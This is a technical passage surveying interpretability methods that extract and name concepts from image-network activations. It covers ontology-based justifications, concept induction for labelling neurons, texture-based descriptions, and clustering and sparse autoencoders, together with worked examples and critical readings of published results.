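A concept's relevance does not always predict how easily it can be extracted from a network. Most type C trains in the dataset happened to be long, so the type C network represented "long train" even though that concept is irrelevant to type C. "Long wagon" is relevant to type B but was harder to extract from the type B network, which had learned two other concepts that make it redundant.

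A procedure called Input Reduce finds the neurons that a mapping network needs. It starts at the main network's last layer, trains a mapping network on that layer's activations, drops the least important 20% and trains again. It then adds the best set found so far to the neurons of the previous layer and repeats the process, until a layer brings no improvement. The table shows the results for the type A network.

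| Concept | Accuracy with all 10,480 activations | Accuracy with selected activations | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight wagon | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| War train | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
| Empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
| Reinforced car | 99.5% | 99.3% | 4 |

A mapping network could do most of the recognition itself, and we could then learn little about the main network from the mapping network's accuracy. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore also trained ordinary image networks to recognise the same concepts directly from the pictures, choosing among 22 designs. The mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially with few labelled examples, so the main network must already have done much of the processing needed to recognise the concepts. The researchers also moved a grey square across 100 pictures to see where it lowered the mapping networks' outputs. For a train with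 two long wagons, the output for "long wagon" fell only when the square partly covered both. The researchers judged by eye that the outputs responded sensibly in 94% of the pictures.

### From observations to a justification

Suppose the mapping networks output 0.97 for "reinforced car", 0.94 for "passenger car" and 0.08 for "long wagon", and the main network classifies the train as type A. Rounding turns the three numbers into facts about the train, which the reasoner adds to the ontology.

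| Step | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The train has a reinforced car. | Mapping network |
| 2 | The train has a passenger car. | Mapping network |
| 3 | A train with both is a war train. | Ontology |
| 4 | The train is a war train. | Steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | War trains are type A. | Ontology |
| 6 | The train is type A. | Steps 4 and 5 |

Abduction is the search for premises that would account for a given conclusion. Here the premises must come from the observed concepts and the axioms. They can be reduced to a justification quite simply, for instance by deleting statements one at a time and restoring any without which the conclusion no longer follows. This removes "no long wagon" and keeps the other two observations and both axioms. A train can have several justifications, for example if the mapping networks also wrongly classify it as empty.

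A justification can add information to the network's answer. Type B trains are either passenger trains or long freight trains, so the answer "type B" leaves both possibilities open. In one published example, the mapping networks detected "long train" and "freight train" but not "passenger train", so the justification identified the train as a long freight train.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested 1,000 pictures per network, using four mapped concepts for each.

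| Main network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

"Correct" means the mapping networks were right about the concepts in the picture. If the main network overlooked a reinforced car and the mapping network accurately reflected this, the result would count as an error. The type A test was also fairly easy. Its four concepts, listed in the first table, included "war train" and "empty train", which together make up type A. A justification could therefore be the single step from "war train" to "type A".

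### Extracting all the concepts at once

An ontology with 50 relevant concepts and a main network with 20 layers would require 1,000 mapping networks if engineers tried every combination. Ponomarev and Agafonov, in *Ontology Concept Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), looked for a way to test fewer. They found that the accuracy of extracting a concept tends to rise up to some layer and then fall. In a standard image network trained on type A, "empty wagon" became easier to extract up to layer 14 and then harder, while "empty train" remained easy. Their algorithm starts with the concepts closest to type A in the ontology. It then looks for the simpler concepts that define them, but only in the layer where it found the first concepts and in earlier layers.

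The fading of "empty wagon" suggests that the network builds its concepts in roughly the order of the definitions. But the algorithm assumes this order, so its results aren't further evidence for it.

In *Ontology-Based Post-Hoc Explanations via Simultaneous Concept Extraction* (2022), the same researchers replaced the separate mapping networks with a single one that extracts all the concepts. This network condenses each layer's activations, combines them in shared layers and has a separate output for each concept. Agafonov and Ponomarev, in *RevelioNN* (2023), made this design available in a software library for binary image classifiers.

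RevelioNN passes the probability of each concept to BUNDLE, a reasoner for uncertain statements, and ranks the justifications by confidence. In one example with simple shapes, the ontology puts any picture with a star and an ellipse in class C1, so confidence in a justification that uses this rule depends on the probabilities of both shapes.

Engineers can also train the simultaneous network with the semantic loss, so that it learns from the ontology as well as from labels. This helps when labels are scarce, but it pushes the extracted concepts towards agreement with the ontology. If the main network represented a train both as empty and as carrying passengers, the mapping network might output only one of the two, which would mask the contradiction.

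RevelioNN also assumes that the relevant concepts fully determine the class. This holds for its pizza example, where the class is defined as pizzas with bacon or pepperoni, or with both tomatoes and onions, but few real diagnoses have such a complete definition.

In *Studying Trustworthiness of Neural-Symbolic Models for Enterprise Model Classification via Post-Hoc Explanation* (2024), Smirnov, Agafonov and Shilov used the library to compare networks that classify business diagrams from the number of nodes of each type. One network had received the conclusions of expert rules as extra inputs. The researchers concluded that it deserves more trust because 15 of the 20 node types were easiest to extract from it. This is doubtful, since the average accuracies were close and the node counts were themselves inputs. The mapping networks therefore measured how much of the input could be recovered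 from the activations, and a network that discarded an irrelevant node type would score worse.

### Inducing a theory of the classifier

If no ontology defines the class, a program can try to learn a definition from the mapped concepts. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, used DL-Learner, which learns definitions in description logic. The facts *K* are the outputs of the mapping networks for 3,000 pictures, and the examples are the main network's own answers. DL-Learner searches for a short definition *H* such that, as far as possible,

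K and H together imply "x is type A" exactly when the network classifies x as type A.

With 11 concepts to choose from, the most common definition learned for type A was "war train or empty train", the same as in the ontology. The table gives the fidelity of the definitions learned with different vocabularies, as reported in the slides *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* (Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022).

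| Concepts available | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 concepts about trains and wagons | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Kinds of train only | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Properties of wagons only | 94.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Five random concepts, without "reinforced car" | 50.2% | 92.5% | 76.8% |

The wagon vocabulary led to a less obvious definition of type A: (passenger car or no freight wagon) and (reinforced car or no passenger car). This is equivalent to the familiar definition, because a train meets it only if it has both a passenger car and a reinforced car or is empty. Not every run found a good definition, and fidelity for type A had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

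With the five random concepts, the best definition of type A was "every train". Such low fidelity at least shows the user that the vocabulary is inadequate.

To test whether the theories reflect the network or only the data, the researchers added four signals to the pictures, two at the top and two at the bottom. Whenever a top signal was on, so was a bottom one, and vice versa. A network that had to detect whether any signal was on could therefore look at either pair. Using the dataset's labels as facts, DL-Learner always based its definition on the bottom signals. Using mapping networks for 50 different main networks instead, it based the definition on the top pair for 22% of them, the bottom pair for 42% and other combinations for 36%.

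The theories thus depend on what each network represents. Switching off only the top signals would test more directly whether a network uses them. Ferreira and colleagues present the experiments as evidence that the theories are faithful to the networks' representations. Two of the researchers, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, wrote more cautiously in 2025 that the induced theories mostly capture correlations between the concepts and the output.

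Fulde (2023), in a review also titled *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, doubts that the results would hold for natural images. Fidelity depended strongly on the accuracy of the mapping networks (a correlation of 0.82), and concepts are harder to extract from photographs than from drawings. Fulde also considers labelling too expensive for networks that recognise thousands of things. Patronilo (2025), in *Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies*, tries to avoid concept labels by training a new network in two parts, one for the concepts and one for the task. This makes the method ante hoc, and learning concepts without labels risks reasoning shortcuts.

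### Whether the network follows the argument

The proof uses the main network's answer only as the conclusion to reach, so two networks that compute that answer differently can receive the same justification. Like other probes, mapping networks don't show whether the main network uses the concepts they detect.

In their 2025 experiments, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested this by changing the activations. For each concept, they selected the neurons whose activations differ most clearly between pictures with and without it. They then set these neurons to their median values for pictures with the concept, which they call injecting the concept, or to their median values for pictures without it. Changing between 11 and 21 of the roughly two million neurons was enough. The ontology predicts when the answer should change, and the table shows how often the type A network behaved as predicted.

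| Concept | Added, answer should change | Added, answer should stay | Removed, answer should change | Removed, answer should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced car | 99.8% | 99.0% | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| Passenger car | 92.8% | 98.8% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| War train | 97.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Empty train | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.4% |

This is much stronger evidence than a justification alone. However, the researchers picked the number of neurons that best produced the predicted answers on a small validation set, which favours agreement with the ontology. The second column partly reduces this concern, because neurons that simply pushed the output towards type A would also have changed answers that should have stayed the same. The results still do not confirm every step of the argument. One could test whether the network goes from "reinforced car" to "war train" by injecting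 "reinforced car" and checking whether the mapping network for "war train" responds.

The method worked well on real photographs of traffic signs, where 91–100% of answers were as predicted. Covering the faces of Rhodesian ridgebacks in photographs reduced a standard network's accuracy for this dog breed from 70% to 36%, and injecting "Rhodesian ridgeback face" raised it to 64%. But all the example faces belonged to ridgebacks, so the selected neurons may represent the breed as a whole.

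*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for sufficient concepts in the network's behaviour instead of in an ontology, by erasing concepts and checking whether the prediction changes. For one correctly classified picture of a ship, the concept "harbour" was sufficient for the prediction. No sensible ontology would define a ship by its harbour, so a reasoner that relied on an ontology would miss this explanation.

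### When the network and the ontology disagree

The main network was not trained on the ontology and can contradict it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite injected "empty train" into the type A network for 1,000 trains with passenger cars. In 95.6% of cases, the mapping network for "passenger car" then indicated that there was none. But when they injected "passenger car" for 1,000 empty trains, the mapping network for "empty train" changed its output to "not empty" in only 2% of cases. The network apparently has not learned that a train with a passenger car cannot be empty. This hardly matters for real pictures, since none show both. But a justification that calls a train "not empty" because it has a passenger car would be misleading about this network, even though it is valid in the ontology.

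Contradictory observations are also a problem for the reasoner because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. If the mapping networks classify a train as both empty and having a passenger car, the reasoner can prove both "type A" and "not type A". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest removing the fewest observations needed to make the rest consistent, or using a logic that tolerates contradictions. If an argument is incomplete, abduction can supply the smallest missing observation, but that observation is a guess about the picture.

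Sometimes the observations are consistent but imply a different answer from the network's. For example, the observations might include a reinforced car and a passenger car, and so imply type A, when the network's answer is "not type A". A person then has to look at the picture to find the fault.

| What the person finds | Probable fault |
|---|---|
| Both cars are there, and the train is type A. | The main network's answer |
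| One of the cars is not there. | The mapping network, or the main network's perception of the car |
| Both cars are there, but experts agree that the train is not type A. | The ontology |

Many such alarms will be false. If the main network and both mapping networks are each wrong on 1% of trains, then over 1,000 trains the main network will make about 10 errors and the mapping networks about 20 between them, although not every mapping error changes the conclusion.

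Injecting a concept can help locate an error in the network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite examined type A trains that the network had wrongly rejected. When the mapping network had failed to detect a reinforced car in the picture, injecting that concept corrected the answer in 96.1% of cases, compared with 98.7% for undetected passenger cars.

In 2021, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite proposed using such conflicts to find errors in ontologies, but this remains a proposal. For example, if the definition of type A left out empty trains, the network would keep classifying them as type A and the reasoner would find no justification. Repeated failures like these suggest a missing axiom more strongly than scattered ones do. They could also come from biased training pictures, as with the long trains of type C, so an expert would have to check the definition against the domain before changing it.

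## Naming what single neurons respond to

With probes and mapping networks, an analyst starts with a concept and looks for activations that match it. An analyst can also start with a single neuron and look for a name that fits the inputs that activate it. This removes the need to guess which concepts the network has learned, although the vocabulary of candidate names must still contain a suitable one.

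### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau and colleagues introduced an early systematic method, Network Dissection, in 2017. An image network applies the same neuron to every patch of a picture, so the neuron's activations form a map. Network Dissection keeps the patches where the activation exceeds a threshold and compares them with regions that people have outlined and labelled as a colour, material, object and so on. The usual measure of overlap is

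overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 patches across all pictures. Circles cover 80 patches, and the neuron is active on 50 of them, so the overlap is 50/(100 + 80 − 50) = 0.38. Double walls cover 60 other patches, and the neuron is active on 40 of them, so the overlap is 40/(100 + 60 − 40) = 0.33. The best single name would be "circle", but circles cover only half of the patches on which the neuron is active.

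In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended the method to logical combinations of labels. "Circle or double wall" covers 140 patches, 90 of them active, and its overlap is 90/150 = 0.60. Some of the combinations they found described an abstract idea, and others joined unrelated things. Both versions need outlines for every concept, which take a lot of work to draw.

### Searching for a description

Concept induction needs only a list of what each picture contains. Its inputs are positive examples *P*, negative examples *N* and background knowledge *K*. A program searches for a class expression *E* such that

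K implies E(p) for every p in P, and K does not imply E(n) for any n in N.

To name a neuron, the analyst uses pictures that activate it strongly as positives and those that activate it weakly or not at all as negatives. Often no expression covers every positive and excludes every negative, so the program ranks each candidate expression *E* by coverage, the fraction of all examples that are either positives *E* covers or negatives it excludes.

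This small example search uses an invented neuron with a maximum activation of 10. Pictures that activate it at 8 or above are positives, and those that activate it at 2 or below are negatives.

| Train | Activation | Wagons | Used as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | Reinforced passenger car | Positive |
| 2 | 9.1 | Long passenger car | Positive |
| 3 | 8.4 | Long freight wagon | Positive |
| 4 | 5.0 | Passenger car, empty wagon | Left out |
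| 5 | 1.6 | Long empty wagon | Negative |
| 6 | 0.7 | Reinforced empty wagon | Negative |
| 7 | 0.0 | Empty wagon | Negative |

The background knowledge states that passenger cars and freight wagons are loaded wagons.

| Description | Positives covered | Negatives excluded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a reinforced car | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Has a long wagon | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Has a passenger car | 2 | 3 | 0.83 |
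| Has a loaded wagon | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Has no empty wagon | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

Nobody labelled any picture "loaded wagon". The program can use this class only because the hierarchy connects it to the labels. The last two descriptions tie, although they mean different things. The cut-offs removed train 4, the only picture that could separate them, so the analyst would have to test new trains that have both a loaded and an empty wagon.

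DL-Learner, the program that induced definitions of type A from mapped concepts, searches by refinement, starting with a very general class and repeatedly generating more specific versions and keeping the best. It calls a reasoner to check each candidate, which is slow when the ontology is large. Sarker and Hitzler (2019), in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, designed a faster program, ECII, which calls the reasoner once to determine which classes each individual belongs to. It then builds candidates from these classes and scores them by comparing sets. To gain this speed, ECII searches fewer kinds of expression and uses quick scores that are sometimes wrong.

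| Task | Axioms | DL-Learner: time | DL-Learner: accuracy | ECII: time | ECII: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michalski's trains, a classic small problem | 273 | 0.01 s | 1.00 | 0.05 s | 1.00 |
| Scene photographs, medium | 7,300 | 983 s | 1.00 | 21 s | 0.67 |
| Scene photographs, larger | 12,193 | 4,500 s (time limit) | 0.38 | 51 s | 0.94 |

On the larger task, DL-Learner had got no further than "the picture contains something" when its time ran out.

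### Names for the neurons of a scene classifier

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) applied ECII to a network that sorts photographs into ten scene types, such as bathroom, street and skyscraper, with about 86% accuracy on validation pictures. The researchers examined the 64 neurons in the dense layer just before the output, because late layers tend to respond to whole objects. As background knowledge they used a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, and a program linked each object label in 1,370 photographs to the class with the same spelling.

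Neuron 1's maximum activation was 10.90. Pictures that reached at least 80% of this (8.72) were positives, and pictures that stayed at or below 20% (2.18) were negatives. The best description was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. The researchers then searched Google Images for "crosswalk" and ran 186 of the results through the network. Of these, 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron, as did 28.9% of the pictures found with the labels of other neurons. The researchers counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron, no matter how many other pictures also did.

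Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated. The researchers confirmed labels for 20 of the other 50, or 40%. They tested these labels for significance on a fifth of the downloaded pictures, which they had set aside, and 19 of the 20 neurons had significantly higher activations for pictures of their label than for other pictures. The exception was the neuron labeled "building", which activated for 81% of the building pictures and 73% of the others.

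A confirmed label means that most pictures of the thing activate the neuron at least slightly. The published text defines "activated" as reaching 80% of the maximum, but this cannot be right. In the significance test, 91% of the crosswalk pictures activated neuron 1, with an average activation of 4.17. If 91% had reached the 80% threshold of 8.72, the average would have been about 8 or more. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists the same percentages under "above zero".

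High coverage is also weak evidence that a label is right. Coverage was above 0.96 for every active neuron, including the one labelled "paper towels and jar", which none of the 87 test pictures activated. It was probably this high because negatives greatly outnumber positives. With 5 positives and 1,000 negatives, a description that fits no picture would have a coverage of 1,000/1,005, or 0.995. The support for the labels therefore comes from the test on new pictures.

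#### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compared concept induction with two methods that rely on other neural networks. CLIP-Dissect needs no object labels. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture, to score each test picture against each of 20,000 common English words. It then gives the neuron the word whose scores across the pictures best match the neuron's activations. The second method gave GPT-4, a language model, the object labels of the positive pictures and of a few negative ones, and prompted it to name what set the positives apart.

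| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues, who developed the concept induction method, rank it first because it produced the most varied labels. GPT-4 named seven more neurons but produced five fewer different labels, and that gap narrows to four after the significance test. The paper reports 19 different labels for concept induction and 12 for GPT-4 after the test, but its detailed results support 18 and 14. The concept induction count should exclude "Building", and the GPT-4 count should include two labels that each failed for one neuron but passed for others.

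A better argument for concept induction is that its labels are more specific. Thirteen of GPT-4's 27 confirmed labels are scene types that the network was trained to output, such as "bathroom". Learning that a neuron just before the output responds to bathrooms explains little about how the network recognises them. A label such as "shower stall and cistern" would explain more, if that is what the neuron responds to.

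### Neurons with several names

More than one label often passes the test for the same neuron. The last column of the table shows what share of the pictures found with other labels also activated the neuron. These other pictures differ somewhat from row to row.

| Neuron | Label | Pictures of the label | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Night table | 90.4% | 56.7% |
| 3 | Pillow | 98.2% | 61.3% |
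| 3 | Dresser | 95.3% | 66.2% |
| 3 | Bedroom | 97.6% | 63.0% |
| 18 | Slope | 92.1% | 69.9% |
| 18 | Outdoor scenery | 92.1% | 73.9% |
| 18 | Dining | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| 54 | Skyscraper | 98.7% | 70.4% |
| 54 | Hedgerow and hedge | 91.2% | 68.5% |

The names for neuron 3 are related to one another. The neuron may respond to bedrooms in general, or to one piece of furniture that most bedroom pictures include. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities because the pictures contain several of the named things. Testing isolated objects, such as a pillow on a plain background, would help.

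Neuron 54 may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, including skyscrapers and hedges. Neuron 18 has three confirmed labels, but it activates for about 70% of all pictures, so a label needs only a modest advantage over that rate to reach 80%. Its labels may therefore reflect the lenient test more than what the neuron responds to.

Polysemantic neurons are expected in a distributed representation, which lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. Dalal and colleagues therefore tested neurons in groups for concepts such as "skyscraper", requiring several neurons with related labels to activate together.

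| Neurons that must all activate | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

The group of four makes far fewer false detections than any of its members, but it misses a fifth of the skyscrapers. Nobody can test every group, since 64 neurons form 2⁶⁴ groups, about 18 billion billion. The researchers started from neurons whose labels are related, so they could find only groups in which each member already had a fitting label.

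A concept can also be detected from the whole layer when the neuron named after it doesn't detect it reliably. Only 5.7% of fire hydrant pictures activated the neuron labelled "fire hydrant", compared with 13.2% of other pictures. A linear probe using all 64 activations still recognised pictures of fire hydrants with 92.5% accuracy.

### How often a name is wrong

To tell what the network has detected, a user needs to know how often the named thing is present when its neuron is active. Ignoring weak activations makes false detections rarer. The neuron for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, activates for 85.0% of pictures without one, but its activation exceeds 40% of its maximum for only 19.7% of these pictures and 60% for 2.9%. However, Dalal and colleagues give the share of correctly detected pictures only for activations above zero, so a user cannot tell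 how many real central reservations a higher threshold would miss.

They define a neuron's error margin as the share of pictures without the concept that still activate it. For "buffet" this is 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of the maximum, and they conclude that a detection of a buffet is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This does not follow, because the chance that a detection is wrong also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet and the neuron detects them all. If it also activates for 12.4% of the other 9,900, about 1,225 of its 1,325 detections are wrong, or 92%.

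The margins did not always hold for new pictures either. When the researchers checked them on 1,050 photographs from the dataset that the network's training pictures came from, the margin for "buffet" rose to 25.8%. They compared error rates on these photographs with those on the web pictures for 33 labels at four thresholds, and report a significantly lower rate on the photographs in 72 of the 132 comparisons. They present a final test as confirmation that the margins hold, but it used only these 72 cases.

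### What the annotations leave out

Concept induction assumes that an object is absent from an image if nobody labelled it. If annotators often overlooked pillows, some negative examples would contain unlabelled pillows, and the program would wrongly count those images as ones that "pillow" excludes. The scene photographs have unusually detailed labels, but Dalal and colleagues found the labels too incomplete for measuring error rates and paid people to add more.

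The test pictures depend on which meaning of the label the search engine's results show. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the study, notes that "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name. "Buffet" may be a similar case. The word can mean a sideboard, and "sideboard" was the top-ranked label for the same neuron. However, only 21% of sideboard pictures activated the neuron, compared with 84% of buffet pictures. If the search for "buffet" returned mostly tables of food, the researchers confirmed a different concept from the one ECII had found.

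The choice of examples matters too. The early version examined only the 29 neurons that activated for more than half of the pictures, and one of its settings treated activations below 50% of the maximum as negative. For one neuron, the 50 best expressions then reduced to 15 words, such as "table", "floor", "ceiling" and "window", which describe almost any room.

Finally, a vocabulary of objects cannot describe a neuron's response to anything other than objects. Dalal and colleagues consider it likely that colours, contrasts or the arrangement of lines also activate some neurons. For instance, most of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, which suggests that it responds to something in photographs not covered by the label "crosswalk".

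### Textures in crop-image networks

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026), Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi replaced object names with measurements of texture, edges and shape. They studied networks that recognise crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases. An earlier study had shown that some of these networks classify surprisingly well from a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, which usually shows little more than background. Dalal and colleagues investigated what the neurons respond to in such patches.

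A program computed 338 numbers for each patch and divided the range of each number into intervals, which became classes in an ontology. DL-Learner could then describe a neuron with an expression such as "the patch has a value between 0.105 and 0.150 for the third Gabor filter". A Gabor filter measures stripes of a certain width and direction. This method needs no human labels, but few users would understand the resulting expressions without help.

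The experiment covered five datasets, five patch positions, four network designs and three depths. At each depth, the researchers first discarded the quarter of the neurons whose activations varied least. From the rest, they kept the 100 whose activations correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with the network's confidence, and then the 50 of those that varied most. Some layers have 2,048 neurons, so the results describe a small, deliberately chosen subset and cannot be used to estimate how many neurons in a layer have a readable meaning.

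#### Significance and effect size

The researchers matched each selected neuron with several families of measurements, which gave 105,000 pairs. DL-Learner returned a description for 77,027 of them, but some were useless. All 7,759 descriptions for the shape measurements called Zernike moments were just "Thing", the class that contains everything. In the end, 48,013 pairs were fit for testing on held-out patches.

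A pair had to pass two tests. The first was a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all patches by activation and checks whether those that fit the description rank higher than chance would explain. The second was a minimum effect size, measured by Cliff's delta:

δ = P(fitting patch activates more) − P(fitting patch activates less)

The probabilities refer to a randomly chosen pair of patches, one that fits the description and one that doesn't. The minimum was 0.33, which means that, without ties, the fitting patch has the higher activation in about 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for a useless description. A confirmed description can therefore get the order wrong in about a third of pairs.

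Of the 48,013 pairs, 22,332 were significant, and 13,164 (27.4% of all pairs) also had a large enough effect. At a significance level of 5%, about 2,400 pairs would have been significant even if no description had anything to do with its neuron, so most of the significant results are probably real. The share of significant pairs with a large enough effect differs greatly between datasets. It was 2,164 of 6,046 for cassava, which has over 21,000 pictures, and 1,641 of 1,642 for WeedCrop, which has fewer than 3,000. Smaller differences become significant as the sample grows, so a large dataset can have more significant pairs with small effects.

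#### Depth and reliance on the background

On average, the researchers confirmed 40.2% of pairs at middle depth, 26.9% further on and 12.0% in deep layers. Part of this decline comes from the choice of measurements. A language model chose which families to test in which layers, and the two with the highest confirmation rates, edges (64.5%) and Gabor filters (60.9%), were tested only at middle depth. The fairest comparison is within families tested at all three depths, such as Tamura features, which measure properties like coarseness. Their rate fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%.

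The decline seems real but less steep than the averages suggest. Neurons in deep layers tend to respond to objects and their parts, which a vocabulary of textures doesn't include, so the decline also doesn't mean that these neurons are harder to understand.

In the results, networks that rely heavily on the background do not tend to have more neurons with a describable response to background patches, although one might expect them to.

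| Dataset | Accuracy on patches, above chance | Confirmed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 points | 28.0% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 points | 40.5% |
| Cassava | 13.6 points | 19.2% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 points | 22.0% |
| WeedCrop | 41.1 points | 29.0% |

Five datasets are too few to rule out a connection, but there is little reason to expect one, since a neuron can respond to the texture of soil whether or not the rest of the network uses that response. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a low share of confirmed pairs that a network ignores the background.

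### From a neuron's name to the decision

A neuron's name describes what activates it, but the decision depends on what the network does with that activation. This would be easy to find out in the scene classifier, where the 64 neurons feed directly into the output layer and each scene type's score is a weighted sum of their activations. If neuron 54 had a weight of 0.6 for "skyscraper" and an activation of 4, it would add 2.4 to that score, even if a hedge had caused the activation. The published results list the names without these weights, so a reader cannot tell which scene types' scores a neuron raises or lowers.

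The output layer also uses weak activations, which the name may not describe at all. The neuron for "central reservation" has an average activation of 7.43 for pictures of central reservations and 3.71 for other pictures. If 5% of a user's pictures show one, about 90% of the neuron's total activation comes from pictures without one. The name then describes only a small part of what the neuron contributes to the network's decisions.

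In deeper networks, and for neurons in earlier layers, the weights alone are not enough because later layers combine the activations in complicated ways. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their associations do not establish which features influence the classification, and suggest changing the features to find out. One could also change the neurons, as de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did when they injected concepts into the type A network. But switching off one neuron at a time could be misleading. Neurons 22 and 54 both respond to skyscrapers, so the network might still recognise a skyscraper with either one switched off, but not with both off.

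## Extracting concepts without a list and naming them afterwards

Probes and neuron labels both depend on a vocabulary prepared in advance, which may lack a word for what the network relies on. Other methods therefore start by searching the activations for recurring patterns, which a person or a language model then names. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to list, but the names have no fixed definitions. The ontology defines "passenger car", for example, but the same term used to name a pattern is a guess about what the pattern's examples have in common.

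### Clusters and factors

ACE (Ghorbani et al., 2019) cuts pictures of one class into segments of several sizes, runs each segment through the network and clusters the segments. Each cluster supplies the examples for a concept activation vector, and TCAV estimates that concept's influence on the class. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that the clusters have no labels, so a person has to inspect them. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) object in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* that ACE cuts up the pictures without using the network, so the segments need not match anything the network distinguishes. An isolated segment also looks unlike the complete pictures the network was trained on.

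CRAFT (Fel and colleagues, 2023) finds its concepts in the activations themselves. It arranges the activations of many image patches in a table *A*, with one row per patch, and approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

A ≈ U · W

Each row of *W* is a direction, and *U* gives the amount of each direction in every patch. A patch with the values 2 and 0.5 in *U* has activations close to twice the first direction plus half the second. CRAFT then traces the concepts back to the pixels for one class at a time. According to Boubekki and Clemmensen, this leaves parts of the image unexplained.

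Boubekki and Clemmensen clustered activations and predicted the class from the clusters alone, which shows how much information the clusters retain. With ten clusters for each of 200 bird species, they reached 75.2% accuracy using the last block of layers, compared with 79.1% for the original network. Adding two earlier blocks gave more detailed maps of the picture but reduced accuracy to 52.8%.

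### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild one layer's activations from a few directions, chosen from a much larger set. It is based on the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. This would explain polysemantic neurons, since many directions overlap in each neuron.

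The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of feature values *z*, and the decoder turns *z* back into an approximation x̂:

z = f(E · x + e)

x̂ = D · z + d

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, *e* and *d* are constants, and *f* turns negative sums into zero. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features. Some versions replace the penalty by keeping only the *k* largest feature values.

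Suppose a layer of the type A network has three neurons, and one picture produces the activation (3, 4, 2). An invented autoencoder with four features processes it like this:

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 · 3 + 1.25 · 4 − 6 = 5 | 5 | (3, 4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 | 1.9 | (0, 0, 1.9) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 − 0.8 · 4 = −0.2 | 0 | none |
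| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 4 − 1.5 · 3 = −0.5 | 0 | none |

The contributions add up to (3, 4, 1.9), so the reconstruction loss is 0.1² = 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 and the total loss is 0.70. Features 2, 3 and 4 at 1.9, 3 and 4 would give the same reconstruction but a total loss of 0.90, so training favours the first solution.

The features have no names yet. Suppose an analyst looks through the pictures that activate each one and finds dark backgrounds for feature 2, passenger cars for feature 3, reinforced cars for feature 4, and trains with both kinds of car for feature 1. The analyst has discovered that the network registers the background, a concept nobody had listed. However, feature 3 has a value of zero for this picture, although the train has a passenger car, because using feature 1 incurs a smaller penalty than using features 3 and 4 together. A value of zero is therefore poor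 evidence that the concept is absent. Chanin and colleagues (2025) described a closely related fault called feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover.

Real autoencoders are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained one on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoder had 73,728 features, 32 for each of the layer's 2,304 activations, and used between 80 and 320 features at a time.

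### Naming the features

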